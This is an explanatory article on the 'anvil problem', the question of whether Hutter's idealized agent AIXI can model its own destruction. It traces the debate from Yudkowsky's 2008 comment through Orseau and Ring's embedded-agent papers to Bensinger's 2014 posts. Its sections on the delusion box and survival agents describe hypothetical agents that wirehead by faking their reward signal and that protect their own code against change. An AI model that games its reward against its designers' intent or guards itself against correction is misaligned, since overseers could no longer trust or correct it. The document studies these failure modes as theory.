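# The anvil problem: whether AIXI could foresee its own destruction

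## How AIXI works, and the objection of 2008

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 to specify how an agent should act if it had unlimited computing power, knew nothing about its surroundings and had to collect as much reward as possible. The name combines "AI" with the Greek letter ξ (xi), Hutter's symbol for the theory's central probability distribution. No computer can evaluate AIXI's formula exactly, but theorists still measure other agents against it. For instance, *From AGI to ASI* (2026) presents AIXI as the upper bound of the Legg-Hutter score, which measures machine intelligence by averaging an agent's expected reward over all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight.

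The anvil problem is an objection to AIXI as a standard for agents with bodies. In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI safety researcher, claimed that an AIXI running on real hardware would at some point drop an anvil on its own head, because it could not understand that an event in the world might change its own computations. More computing power would not help, because the fault he alleged is in AIXI's definition.

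### The formula

AIXI and its environment take turns. At step k the agent outputs an action aₖ, such as the movement of a limb. The environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation oₖ (a camera image, say) and a number rₖ, the reward. Then the next step begins. In the notation of Hutter's *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), AIXI chooses its action at step k as follows:

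aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) (rₖ + … + rₘ) · Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

Each "max" or "Σ" ranges over the symbol in parentheses after it. The formula is easiest to read from right to left.

Each q is a program for a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. The program reads actions and prints percepts, so it serves as a hypothesis about how the world responds to the agent. The last sum includes only programs that, given the actions a₁ to aₘ, print exactly the percepts received so far, followed by the future percepts under consideration. A program that gets even one past percept wrong is permanently excluded. The programs together form AIXI's hypothesis class, the set of environments it gives some probability.

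The term ℓ(q) is the length of the program in bits, and 2^(−ℓ(q)) is its weight. This weighting is called the Solomonoff prior, after Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1964 as a method for predicting sequences. Every extra bit halves the weight, so a program ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of its probability. Newer definitions, such as the one in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), put the weights on semimeasures, which are probability assignments that may sum to less than 1. Some theorists interpret the shortfall as a chance of death.

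The total reward from step k to step m comes next, preceded by alternating sums and maxima. Each sum averages over the possible percepts, and each maximum picks the best action in reply. *Using theoretical models to plan for AI safety* compares AIXI to an idealized chess computer that works through the consequences of every combination of moves, except that AIXI does so for every way the universe might be. The "arg max" at the front returns the action with the highest expected total reward. AIXI performs that action, receives a real percept and repeats the calculation.

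The number m is the horizon, the last step whose reward counts. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, calls it the only significant arbitrary choice in the model. To show how an infinite horizon can fail, Hutter imagines a job that grants l days of holiday after √l consecutive days of work. The best plan with a finite horizon is to work first and then rest until the end. But if the horizon is infinite, a little more work always earns a longer holiday, so the agent never stops working and its reward stays at zero. A discount can replace the cut-off. Hutter suggests multiplying the reward at step k by γ^k, where γ is the agent's probability of surviving each step. The designer sets this probability as a constant, so the agent's actions cannot change it.

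Because AIXI is uncomputable, Hutter also defined a computable variant, AIXItl. It searches through policies (programs that choose actions) that are at most l bits long and use at most t units of computing time per step. Each policy must output an estimate of its future reward along with its action. Before acting, AIXItl generates every string of a fixed length, checks which ones are valid proofs that a policy never overestimates its future reward, and discards every policy without such a proof. At each step it runs the remaining policies and performs the action of the one with the highest estimate. The computing time per step is of the order t·2^l, and for l = 1,000 the factor 2^l alone has more than 300 digits.

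### Where agent and world come apart

A Cartesian agent is one that its designers model as separate from its world, so that nothing in the world can alter how it computes. The term recalls Descartes, who divided mind from matter. The drawing Hutter uses to introduce his agents, including AIXI, shows this division. The agent and the environment are two Turing machines that share a tape for actions and a tape for percepts. Each also has its own work tape for calculations, and the work tapes are "mutually inaccessible". An environment program can print any percepts, but it cannot change a symbol on the agent's work tape.

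The same division appears in the formula's later maximizations. Suppose AIXI is evaluating the option of dropping an anvil at step k. It considers the percepts that might follow, then the best action at step k+1, then the percepts after that, and so on to the horizon. It does this on every branch, including those where the anvil has crushed the computer. The definition assumes that every future action will come from the same maximization, whatever the environment has done. An environment program's output may not depend on those later actions, in which case it hardly matters what they are, but AIXI still goes on choosing them.

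AIXI is also absent from its own hypothesis class, which consists of computable environments. Hutter's *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes AIXI as "only limit-computable", meaning that a program can print a series of guesses that eventually settles on AIXI's action, but nobody can tell when it has settled. Therefore, no environment program can contain an exact copy of AIXI. AIXItl is computable, but it is not among the programs it searches either, because it needs roughly 2^l times the computing time it allows each of them.

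A program that AIXI considers can simulate a robot, the robot's processor and an anvil hanging above them. It can output black camera images and zero rewards from the moment the anvil lands. AIXI can give such a program weight and act on its predictions. But AIXI cannot represent that the calculation weighing these programs is running on the processor under the anvil.

### The comment of 15 March 2008

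Yudkowsky made the objection in a reply to a reader of his essay "Qualitatively Confused", on the blog Overcoming Bias. The reader had remarked that people could build a working AI out of AIXItl if they had enough processor time. Yudkowsky called this a common but false claim and gave three reasons. In the first, he wrote that both AIXI and AIXItl will drop an anvil on their own heads "just to see what happens", meaning that they will test some hypothesis on which the experiment ought to bring reward. He said they will do so because they cannot conceive that any outside event could change "the computational structure of their own operations". He added a separate claim, that AIXI's mathematics assumes a world in which every loss is recoverable.

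The prediction about behaviour is the weakest. AIXI tries something new only when the weighted average of future rewards is higher than for the alternatives. Its hypothesis class includes every computable pattern of reward, so it contains programs in which a falling anvil is followed by large rewards and others in which it is followed only by zeros. Yudkowsky did not calculate the combined effect of these programs on the average, so his "will at some point" is a conjecture.

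Yudkowsky's claim about damage to the agent's own computation is better supported, because it simply describes the private work tapes and the fixed row of maxima. He also said that AIXI could not comprehend the concept of drugs, let alone suicide. Hutter had used the same comparison in 2003 to make the opposite point. He thought AIXI would probably resist tampering with its own reward signal (wireheading), much as most people avoid hard drugs because of the long-term consequences. The two statements are compatible, because Hutter meant a loss of future reward, which AIXI can predict, while Yudkowsky meant a change in the mind doing the predicting.

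The claim about recoverable losses confuses AIXI's definition with the conditions for guaranteeing that it performs well. The definition requires only that the environment be computable. Conditions of the kind Yudkowsky mentioned, which Hutter groups under the name "separability", are needed for the guarantee. Hutter shows why with an example he calls HeavenHell. The agent faces one of two environments and does not know which. In one, a first action of 1 leads to a reward of 1 at every step, and a first action of 0 leads to no reward ever again. In the other, the consequences are reversed. Any agent has to guess, and for each guess there is an environment in which it loses all future reward. So no agent, including AIXI, can come close to the best possible performance in all environments. An anvil overhead presents this kind of choice. AIXI's formula still yields an action, but no general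 theorem guarantees that the action is a good one.

Yudkowsky's other two reasons concern AIXItl and are unrelated to the anvil problem. He argued that a universe with enough computing power to run AIXItl could also run other programs of similar size, which AIXItl could not model. He also objected that AIXItl contains what he called a magical part, the theorem prover that certifies that a policy never overestimates its reward. Hutter had already listed a related limitation, that a good policy may have no proof in its favour, or only one too long for the search to find.

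Hutter had already discussed the death of an agent in 2003, in a passage on "mortal embodied agents". He described a robot that works perfectly until its battery is nearly empty, then stops and receives zero reward from then on. By the time it could learn to recharge itself, it is too late. He concluded that such a robot cannot start from scratch and needs some built-in ability to survive, as animals have reflexes and children have a protected childhood. Both Hutter and Yudkowsky expected an untrained AIXI with a body to be in danger. Hutter attributed the danger to ignorance, which any beginner shares, while Yudkowsky attributed it to an incapacity that no amount of learning would remove.

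### From a comment to the "anvil problem"

The objection reached print four years later, when Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox published "Artificial General Intelligence and the Human Mental Model", a chapter in *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues. They cited a personal communication of 22 August 2011 in which Daniel Dewey, who also worked on the risks of advanced AI, set out a version of the objection. According to the chapter, AIXI does not model itself to work out its future actions. Its definition assumes that it will keep choosing the maximizing action up to the horizon, even where the destruction of the machine is predictable. The formalism leaves out the possibility that a real system can break, contain bugs or rewrite itself. Yampolskiy and Fox called this omission the "Anvil problem" and wrote that "AIXI would not care if an anvil was about to drop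 on its head." This is a milder charge than Yudkowsky's, because an agent indifferent to a falling anvil would not necessarily go and fetch one.

Fox started the entry *Anvil Problem* on the LessWrong wiki, reusing the chapter's wording, and the entry came to include Yudkowsky's sentence and its date. Early versions deny that the missing self-model is the kind of "mere detail" that every abstraction leaves out. A later version grants that from one perspective it is, but argues that future systems may have to protect their goals, refine them or rebuild their own software, and would need a model of themselves to do so.

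### An example with 100 steps left

An invented example helps show what Yudkowsky's prediction depends on. Suppose AIXI has 100 steps left before its horizon, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and ordinary work brings a reward of 0.5 per step. Leaving the anvil alone then brings a total reward of 50. If AIXI drops the anvil, it gets no reward for that step, and 99 steps remain. AIXI assigns a probability of 2% to programs in which the anvil brings a reward of 1 on each of those 99 steps. In the first case below, the remaining 98% goes to business as usual. In the second, one percentage point moves from business as usual to "zero reward for ever".

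| What follows the drop | Reward over 99 steps | Probability, first case | Probability, second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reward of 1 at every step | 99 | 2% | 2% |
| Business as usual | 49.5 | 98% | 97% |
| Zero reward for ever | 0 | 0% | 1% |
| **Expected total** | | **50.49** | **49.995** |

AIXI drops the anvil in the first case, because 50.49 is more than 50, but not in the second. More generally, with n steps left and these rewards, it drops the anvil when the probability of the jackpot exceeds the probability of ruin by more than 1/(n−1). The required gap is about 1 percentage point at 100 steps and 0.1 percentage points at 1,001. With many steps left, losing one step of work matters little, so the decision depends almost entirely on which of the two outcomes AIXI considers more likely.

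The row of zeros is an ordinary computable environment in which AIXI keeps choosing actions but they have no effect, so AIXI needs no concept of death to consider it. In this case, its Cartesian design does not by itself push it towards the anvil. But AIXI needs some basis for assigning a probability to ruin, and experience is an unreliable one. Hutter reports that AIXI's predictions converge on the truth for the actions it takes, but warns that good decisions also require accurate predictions for the actions it does not take. Dropping an anvil on itself is an action AIXI has not yet taken, and once it does, it can no longer learn from the result.

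The prior can supply the probability of ruin instead. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes Jan Leike and Hutter's "dogmatic prior", under which AIXI assigns a high probability to receiving zero reward forever if it departs from a given policy. If that policy avoided the anvil, AIXI would leave the anvil alone. The dispute is over whether AIXI would give ruin enough weight without such a prior.

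## Orseau and Ring's agents that the world can alter, 2011 to 2012

Laurent Orseau of AgroParisTech in Paris and Mark Ring of IDSIA, an AI institute in Switzerland, gradually removed AIXI's separation from the world in four conference papers. They let the environment read the agent's code, then rewrite it, then rewrite the agent's memory, and finally run the agent.

### The Simpleton Gambit

In *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, Orseau and Ring (2011) considered agents that closely resemble AIXI but can modify their own code. The environment can read this code but cannot change it, so any damage to the code is the agent's own decision. Their "Simpleton Gambit" offers such an agent a very high reward, more than it could earn in any other way, if it turns itself into a program that can only repeat a default action. AlexMennen writes in the LessWrong wiki entry *Simpleton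 Gambit* that an agent that maximizes utility would accept, because nothing else brings more. But an agent that misjudges the offer and accepts it is left with a low reward and no way to improve it.

From this work, Orseau and Ring derived a concept of mortality, in which an agent is mortal if its code can change so that it no longer optimizes its utility function, even if the hardware keeps running. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt and three co-authors later stated when the ability to self-modify is harmless. The agent must anticipate the consequences of changing itself and judge the future by its current utility function. AIXI's formula does not account for such changes.

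### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, another 2011 paper by Ring and Orseau, places a device called the delusion box between the agent and the rest of the world. Each of the agent's actions has two parts, an ordinary action and a program for the box. The world responds with an observation, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives the output. At first the box passes everything through unchanged. The agent does not know in advance that the box exists, but Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to believe that the box is there.

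They compared four agents that plan as AIXI does but maximize different things.

| Agent | What it maximizes | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | Total reward over a fixed number of future steps | Sets its reward to 1, the maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that meet a goal, the sooner the better | Produces those observations itself |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next input | Feeds itself a predictable sequence |
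| Knowledge-seeking | The number of possible environments it can rule out, weighted by probability | Does not use it consistently |

For the reward-seeking agent, let p be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and r the average reward it expects if the box exists but goes unused. The agent expects a reward of more than p per step if it uses the box, and less than p·r + (1 − p) if it doesn't, even if it would get a perfect reward in a world without a box. So it starts using the box when p exceeds 1/(2 − r), if not sooner. If r is 0.5, the threshold is two thirds.

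The goal-seeking agent can need much less evidence, because the value of reaching its goal halves with each step of delay. If it can fake success in 3 steps and real success takes 10, it uses the box once p exceeds 2^(3−10), or 1 in 128.

The knowledge-seeking agent has little use for the box because it already knows what it would put in. Orseau explained this in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2013 interview with Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He said that rewards are easy to fake, unlike knowledge. He also admitted that the 2011 agent could mistake noise for information and stare at a detuned television forever. He was then finishing a paper with Tor Lattimore and Hutter on an agent without this defect.

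### When the environment can rewrite the code

So far these agents had nothing to lose by deluding themselves, because nothing could harm them. In the second half of the paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment write to the agent's code as well as read it. The change to the formula is small. When AIXI evaluates a future history h, it adds the value of the best next action:

value of h = reward + max(a) v(h, a)

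In the new version, the environment returns a program c along with each observation, and the next action is whatever c chooses:

value of h = reward + v(h, c(h))

The formula no longer takes a maximum over the agent's future actions. If the environment replaces the agent's code with something useless, the agent forecasts useless actions from then on. AIXI cannot make this forecast about itself, which was Yudkowsky's objection.

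Ring and Orseau also defined a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 at every step at which its code is the same as the original, and 0 otherwise. They argued that a reward-seeking agent with a delusion box can behave in exactly the same way. Their argument covers a special case in which the agent already knows how its environment works and can alter its reward while still seeing everything the world sends, including the true reward. The agent's program is always either the original or a "simpleton" that repeats one action and makes the box output zero. Such an agent sets its reward to 1 while its code is intact and gets 0 once the simpleton takes over, so it maximizes its reward by preserving its code.

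This agent would leave the anvil alone. In the example with 100 steps left, AIXI dropped the anvil because it calculated that this might raise its reward from 0.5 to 1 per step. With a delusion box, the agent already gets 1 at every step, so no experiment can raise its reward, and even a tiny risk to its code is a reason not to try one.

The result is weaker for an agent that still has to learn, since it would first have to find out that anvils damage code. Ring and Orseau thought it "reasonable to assume" that a learning agent would come to behave similarly, but they did not prove it. They presented most of their results as "statements" with "arguments" rather than as theorems. In their model, an infinitely fast device outside the environment also executes the code, so an anvil can change the program but cannot break the processor.

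An agent that values its code can also become too cautious. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the survival agent's program whenever the agent takes a certain action, then restores it one step later. Once the agent considers this environment likely enough, it never takes that action again, so it will not find out if the danger has passed or never existed. Yudkowsky predicted nearly the opposite for AIXI, that it would run a fatal experiment out of curiosity.

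The other agents have mixed motives. The goal-seeking agent might first make itself safe, by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and then delude itself. Or it might pursue its real goal, if that is not too dangerous. The prediction-seeking agent has a harder choice, because it needs information about the world to stay alive, but new information leads to wrong predictions.

The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its code, but survival is not enough for it, since an intact agent can still fail to learn anything. Ring and Orseau concluded that it may be the best design for a general AI. Orseau said in the interview that the agent gives no value to jumping into a trap where every observation would be the same whatever it did. That is a reason to doubt that its search for new information would lead it to try the anvil.

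### How wireheading differs from the anvil

The term "wireheading" recalls experiments of the 1950s in which James Olds and Peter Milner let rats stimulate the reward circuits of their own brains. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard considers the delusion box a precise analogy to wireheading for reward-seeking agents, but a looser one for agents that have no reward signal to seize. Hutter had expected AIXI to resist such tampering because of its harmful long-term consequences. But if the agent can use the delusion box to set its reward to 1 forever at no risk, foresight gives it a reason to do so.

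Wireheading succeeds by the agent's own standard, because AIXI's formula counts reward and the box supplies as much as possible. The only losers are the designers, who wanted the work that the reward was meant to encourage. Dropping the anvil fails by the agent's own standard, because the agent ends up with less reward than it could have had. A better understanding of the world therefore makes a reward-seeking agent more likely to wirehead, but it should make the agent less likely to drop the anvil, provided the agent can represent what the anvil would do.

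In 2014 Rob Bensinger, a writer at MIRI, called the trait behind wireheading "preference solipsism", meaning that the agent ultimately values only its own states. Hibbard had already proposed a remedy in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012). The agent infers a model of its environment from its observations, then calculates utility from the model instead of from the observations. Suppose its task is to keep some plants alive. If it hangs a photograph of healthy plants in front of its camera, its model will contain a photograph and some dying plants, and its utility will fall.

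The difficulty is that the designers must describe the plants before the agent has a model, in terms that will match whatever structures it later learns. A commenter on *Save the princess*, a LessWrong post about AIXI and utility functions, raised the related objection that the agent selects models for how well they predict sensory inputs, and a model that predicts them well may still get the utility wrong.

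Even if the remedy works, it does not solve the anvil problem. An agent can care about real plants and still plan as if it will be there to water them tomorrow, no matter what falls on its processor. Putting the agent into the world does not prevent wireheading either. In *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019) start from AIXI and describe a range of agents that are partly inside their environments. These agents can reason about and modify their internal parts, which gives them new ways to take control of their reward.

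### An agent that the world computes

Orseau and Ring went further in two papers in 2012. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, they let the environment alter the agent's record of the past. They showed that in certain environments only truly random behaviour is optimal, whereas AIXI needs no randomness. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, they then put the whole agent into the environment, in two steps.

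In the first step, agent and environment share memory. The agent's current program proposes its successor, and the environment returns the program that will actually run next, which may be the proposal with a new camera image stored in it or a different program. Separate channels for actions and percepts are unnecessary because the environment can read and write everything in the agent's memory. For every agent, there is an environment that recognizes that agent's code and gives it a reward of 0 at every step, while giving all other agents 1. So no reward-seeking agent can do as well as every other agent in all environments, even in the long run.

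An external device still runs the program at this stage. In the second step, Orseau and Ring remove the device and let the environment do the computing. Hutter's drawing of AIXI had two machines with private work tapes, but here the environment is the only machine, and the agent is the content of one of its tapes. Nobody has to specify how much computing time the agent gets, because that depends on the environment.

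The formula scores the program that the designers load at the start, π₁:

π* = arg max(π₁) V(π₁), where π₁ has at most l bits

V(π₁ … πₜ₋₁) = Σ(πₜ) ρ(πₜ | π₁ … πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ u(π₁ … πₜ) + V(π₁ … πₜ)]

Here πₜ is the content of the agent's memory at step t, and ρ is the probability of that content given the memory's earlier contents. The utility u is a number from 0 to 1, and γₜ is the weight of step t. V adds up the weighted utility over all possible futures, and π* is the starting program with the highest total. Without the limit of l bits, the best starting program might be infinitely long. The limit applies only at the start, so the agent may grow later.

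Orseau and Ring's formula contains a single maximum, taken before anything has happened, whereas AIXI's contains one for every future step. Everything the agent does later results from the world running the agent's program. Orseau and Ring therefore accept that only the processes that set the initial program, such as the programmers, make genuine choices.

An anvil strike needs no special treatment in this model. After the impact, πₜ is a scrambled memory, and ρ assigns it a probability like any other content. V then adds the utility of the later steps, when no working agent exists.

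Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. The agent is a patch of cells, and one pattern inside it is its "heart". Utility is 1 at each step while the heart is intact. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can destroy it. Suppose there are 100 steps of equal weight, with a 50% chance that a glider hits the heart after 20 steps unless the agent moves. A program that ignores gliders has an expected score of 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 100 = 60. A program that always moves out of the way in time scores 100, so it ranks higher under the formula.

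The best program need not understand that it can die. It may avoid gliders by reflex, much like the built-in ability to survive that Hutter wanted for his robot. Likewise, Orseau and Ring say that the best program deals with self-reference in general to whatever extent is useful in its environment. They avoid the anvil problem by moving the evaluation from the agent to the definition that ranks agents.

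Orseau thought that some anvil cases could be handled without this framework. In the 2013 interview, he said that a traditional agent can predict being "killed" by an anvil falling on its body, if the body belongs to the environment and the brain does not. The agent can foresee that it will get no more information or reward and will be unable to act. He considered the traditional framework quite safe as long as nothing can break, age or drug the brain. If something can, the agent may compute differently from how it expects to.

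### What the definition leaves open

The formula works only if somebody supplies ρ, the probabilities of what the world will do. Orseau and Ring suggest a universal distribution like AIXI's, biased with everything people know about the real world, but concede that they "greatly lack insight" into it. If ρ makes a large reward after the anvil's impact more likely than destruction, the highest-scoring program may well drop the anvil. The framework can represent the agent's destruction, but it does not ensure that the probabilities are sensible.

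The framework also barely defines what an agent is. After the first step, the boundary between agent and environment may blur or vanish, and πₜ then only picks out the part of the world that the utility function evaluates. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, grant that the model seems to capture all the problems of being part of the world, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence. Orseau had answered a similar complaint in 2013. He agreed that the framework covers stones, but he blamed the real world for the difficulty, because a real AI might copy itself or spread over many machines, and then nobody could easily say where it ends either.

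Agents in Orseau and Ring's framework also face the difficulty of judging their own successors. Unlike AIXI, such an agent must treat its future self as part of the environment and work out whether that self will behave well. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, studied this with a simplified agent that relies on formal proofs. The agent takes a safe default action unless it finds a proof that an alternative is at least as good. Rewriting its code and leaving it unchanged both count as actions. The model also includes a probability that the boundary between agent and environment will break down at the next step, with a utility for that case, so an anvil poses no difficulty in itself.

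To approve a successor that also relies on proofs, the agent must show that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same mathematical theory, the agent must use that theory to prove that everything the theory proves is true. Theorems of Kurt Gödel and Martin Löb show that this is impossible in any consistent theory of the relevant strength, so the agent cannot approve even an obviously safe rewrite. Fallenstein and Soares call this the Löbian obstacle.

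Simply adding the missing trust as an axiom makes things worse. Suppose the agent wants a button pressed and does not care when. It reasons that it can wait, because its successor will either press the button or have a proof that someone will press it later. Every successor reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares argue that this problem, called the procrastination paradox, does not depend on formal proofs. It can affect any agent that trusts its successor's reasoning too much.

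Fallenstein and Soares discuss two partial solutions, though they do not consider the problem solved. The agent can use a stack of theories, each of which proves the one below it sound, but an agent that starts at level seven can justify only seven rewrites. It can instead use an infinite sequence of theories, each of which proves the next sound, but only for a restricted class of statements, such as that the AI does not destroy the world up to any given time. This allows unlimited rewrites in a version of their model with discounted utility.

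## The 2014 dispute over whether AIXI could learn to avoid destruction

Orseau and Ring dealt with the agent's destruction by replacing AIXI's definition. In two posts on the forum LessWrong in March 2014, Rob Bensinger argued that the definition has to be replaced in some way, because AIXI could never learn from experience that it can die. Bensinger's *The Problem with AIXI* (2014) gives the fuller version of the argument. It is a dialogue between "Rob B", who presents Yudkowsky's arguments and some of Bensinger's own, and Xia, an invented defender of AIXI.

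### An end without precedent

AIXI's hypotheses are programs that print percepts, so AIXI can only predict which percept comes next. Bensinger concluded that it expects its percepts to continue forever. When Xia asks what AIXI would expect to see after the anvil lands, Rob B replies that this depends on its past. If AIXI has always lived in a laboratory, it will probably expect to keep seeing the laboratory. If it has had trouble with grit on its camera lens, it may expect a clearer view once the camera is gone.

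An obvious remedy is to add programs that halt, so that AIXI can predict the end of its percepts. Bensinger replied that such a program always has a shorter alternative that fits the past equally well. For example, if a program has predicted everything so far and will halt when the anvil lands, deleting the halt instruction gives a shorter program that does something else at that point. Both programs fit the past equally well because the original has not halted yet.

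But AIXI averages over all the programs that fit, and k extra bits only divide a program's weight by 2^k. In the example with 100 steps left, programs that predict a jackpot have 2% of the weight. Suppose that programs predicting business as usual and programs predicting ruin share the other 98%, and that predicting ruin takes k more bits than predicting business as usual. Ruin then has a probability of 98% / (2^k + 1). Leaving the anvil alone is worth 50.

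| Extra bits for ruin | Probability of ruin | Expected total if AIXI drops the anvil |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.97% | 49.02 |
| 6 | 1.51% | 49.74 |
| 7 | 0.76% | 50.11 |
| 10 | 0.10% | 50.44 |

So Bensinger's argument needs about 7 extra bits here, and a halt instruction might add more or fewer than that. A program in which an anvil brings the maximum reward for ever also departs from everything AIXI has seen, so it needs extra bits too. A weight of 2% corresponds to between 5 and 6 of them. With a distant horizon, AIXI drops the anvil only if the program that predicts ruin needs more extra bits than the one that predicts maximum reward.

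Bensinger had a reason to think that predicting a halt takes an especially complex hypothesis. Xia points out that after the sequence 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, a Solomonoff predictor would give a high probability to 2, 0, 0, 0 and so on. Rob B answers that an end to all percepts is a different kind of event, more like seeing the word PINEAPPLE after a lifetime of numbers. Xia replies that predicting endless zeros is enough, since it would deter AIXI just as well. Rob B then falls back on a weaker claim, that AIXI's memories at the edge of a cliff will not resemble a countdown, because every earlier run of zeros and every punishment has ended.

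Another commenter, Cyan, a Bayesian statistician, thought that Bensinger had the program lengths the wrong way round. The shortest program that accounts for a long and varied life is probably a description of physics, which covers the agent's processor along with everything else. A program that predicts normal percepts after the processor is crushed needs an exception for that one piece of matter, which makes it longer. A commenter called itaibn0 objected that every program already treats this piece of matter as special, because it has to specify where in the world AIXI's percepts come from. That is true, but a rule such as "read the percepts off this wire" still applies when the wire is dead, and would then presumably give a blank signal without making the program longer. Nobody in the discussion calculated the lengths.

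### Attempts to repair AIXI

Xia's first proposal is to let AIXI observe its own hardware. A scanner reports the state of each transistor as a 0 or a 1, so that AIXI learns how its body and its calculations are related. Rob B grants that AIXI would predict the scanner's output correctly. But AIXI's formula would still calculate every future action as if its memory and maximization were undamaged, whatever the scanner had reported.

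Next, Xia suggests training. Hutter had imagined a human with a reward button, who could lower the reward a little whenever AIXI lifts an anvil or approaches a volcano. AIXI generalizes extremely well, so after eight deadly things it should recognize the ninth. Rob B has several objections:

- AIXI learns what its trainers consider deadly, and it will not fear a danger that it expects them to overlook.
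- A small, brief punishment does not rule out a heap of reward at the bottom of the cliff.
- AIXI will notice that punishments come from a hand near a button, and may test what happens when the hand is gone.

The second objection depends partly on the size of the punishment. In the 100-step example with no probability of ruin, one further step without reward would keep AIXI from dropping the anvil, since 98 × 0.51 = 49.98. The necessary punishment grows with the horizon, to roughly 2% of the remaining steps. Rob B suggests making it about as large as all the reward AIXI could still earn, which would work even if AIXI thought the jackpot likely, but he worries that avoiding it would then dominate everything AIXI does. The third objection is harder to meet, because AIXI's skill at prediction works against its trainers.

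Xia also proposes a special symbol for death. AIXI's percepts consist of 0s and 1s, so the designers could add a 2 and give it a low reward. Rob B points out that the label changes nothing if AIXI still predicts 0s and 1s after the 2. Xia therefore deletes every hypothesis in which anything but 2 follows a 2. The symbol then behaves like death, but it is also equivalent to halting, so the argument about program length applies again. Deleting all hypotheses in which reward continues after a deadly event would be more effective, but the designers would have to list every pattern of pixels that a camera might record just before AIXI is destroyed.

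### The specialists' reply

Bensinger showed drafts to three AIXI researchers and published their comments anonymously. One rejected the premise that death is missing from AIXI's hypotheses. This researcher saw no real difference between receiving no more observations and receiving "black" or "nothing" forever with the worst possible reward. AIXI already considers such streams, like the row of zeros in the 100-step example.

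The specialist gave a similar answer about damage to the agent. Suppose that after step 718 the world changes so that action a₁ has the effect of action a₂. For example, AIXI might decide to stretch out its left arm and see its right arm move. A world that changes in this way is still a computable environment, and so is one where damage changes the effects of the agent's actions in any other computable way. An anvil that makes every later action ineffective is an especially simple case.

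This reply seems right for the purpose of choosing actions, because endless zeros and a complete stop add the same amount to the total reward. A commenter, dankane, described how AIXI might learn that its influence depends on a particular machine. AIXI could notice a computer whose outputs always match its own decisions, make a trivial change to it and see the effects of its actions change accordingly. Bensinger accepted the scenario but said AIXI would regard the computer as a tool, and people experiment less carefully on tools than on themselves. Dankane answered that losing all influence over its future percepts would be reason enough for AIXI to be careful.

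The reply works less well for damage that leaves a functioning but different agent. AIXI's programs can hand control to a damaged successor, but the successor has to be computable, and AIXI is not. A commenter on *Failures of an Embodied AIXI*, a LessWrong post by Nate Soares of MIRI, pointed out that AIXI also has to decide whether to risk such a change without any observations from after one.

The specialist's last point was that any learner, including a human, may not know that something is deadly before trying it. Cyan agreed, saying his children would have been maimed or killed without supervision. Bensinger replied that he was concerned with a different kind of error, arguing that a newborn drops the anvil for lack of data, while AIXI drops it because its prior is wrong. He said his criticism would be "very wrong" if AIXI started without a conception of death but eventually arrived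 at one.

In the discussion of Bensinger's *Bridge Collapse* (2014), an earlier post in the series, another commenter, V_V, had drawn a related distinction between the danger of learning by trial and error when mistakes are irreversible and the problem of planning for changes to oneself. V_V doubted that the first had any general solution without prior knowledge or supervision, while the second seemed easier. On this view, the anvil mostly illustrates the first problem, which Hutter had already shown with HeavenHell. Even an agent that perfectly understood its own hardware would face it.

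A second specialist added that AIXI's hypothesis class already contains programs that stop printing, either because they halt or because they loop without output, and that this can be interpreted as a belief in death. The specialist estimated that, before any experience, the probability of dying at step t is about 2^(−K(t)), where K(t) is the length of the shortest program that prints the number t. The specialist thought that suitable experience could bring the probability of death arbitrarily close to 1, but wanted a proof or a disproof. Later work on semimeasures confirmed that AIXI can represent death in this way.

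### Does updateless decision theory already solve it?

Wei Dai, who had proposed updateless decision theory (UDT), asked Bensinger whether he was writing at length about a solved problem. A UDT agent treats its decision as a mathematical fact about what a certain algorithm returns for a certain input. Mathematical facts have physical consequences. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem implies that no computer searching for a counterexample will ever find one. The agent can likewise consider what would happen in each possible universe if its algorithm returned a given answer everywhere it runs in that universe.

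Another commenter applied this to the anvil, arguing that the agent needs neither a concept of self nor a special rule about death to avoid dropping it on itself. The agent searches its models of the world for everything that depends on its decisions. If it drops the anvil, much less of the world will depend on them afterwards, so it will choose something else unless its preferences are strange.

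Yudkowsky answered that UDT might cover one aspect of the problem. He said it left open which universes to consider, how probable each one is, how to recognize the agent's own algorithm in a heap of atoms, and how an agent can reason about a world too large to simulate. He also asked what happens when the agent installs a new sensor, since his version of UDT chooses a fixed rule that maps sensory inputs to actions.

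Wei Dai agreed that how to assign probabilities to universes was an open problem, but he hoped that a theory of uncertainty about mathematical facts would settle much of the rest. He considered a problem solved once someone had reduced it to another that needed solving anyway. Yudkowsky didn't, so they disagreed largely about what to count as solved. Neither had an agent whose response to a falling anvil anyone could calculate.

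### Bridge hypotheses

Bensinger proposed giving the agent "bridge hypotheses", which are beliefs about how its experiences relate to the physical world. *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, which he wrote up from Yudkowsky's notes, explains them with an imaginary agent called Cai. Cai believes that it is the middle tile in a three-by-three grid. Tiles are black, white or grey, but Cai perceives its four neighbours as patches of cyan, yellow or magenta. It has to work out both the laws by which tiles change and how tiles produce the colours it perceives.

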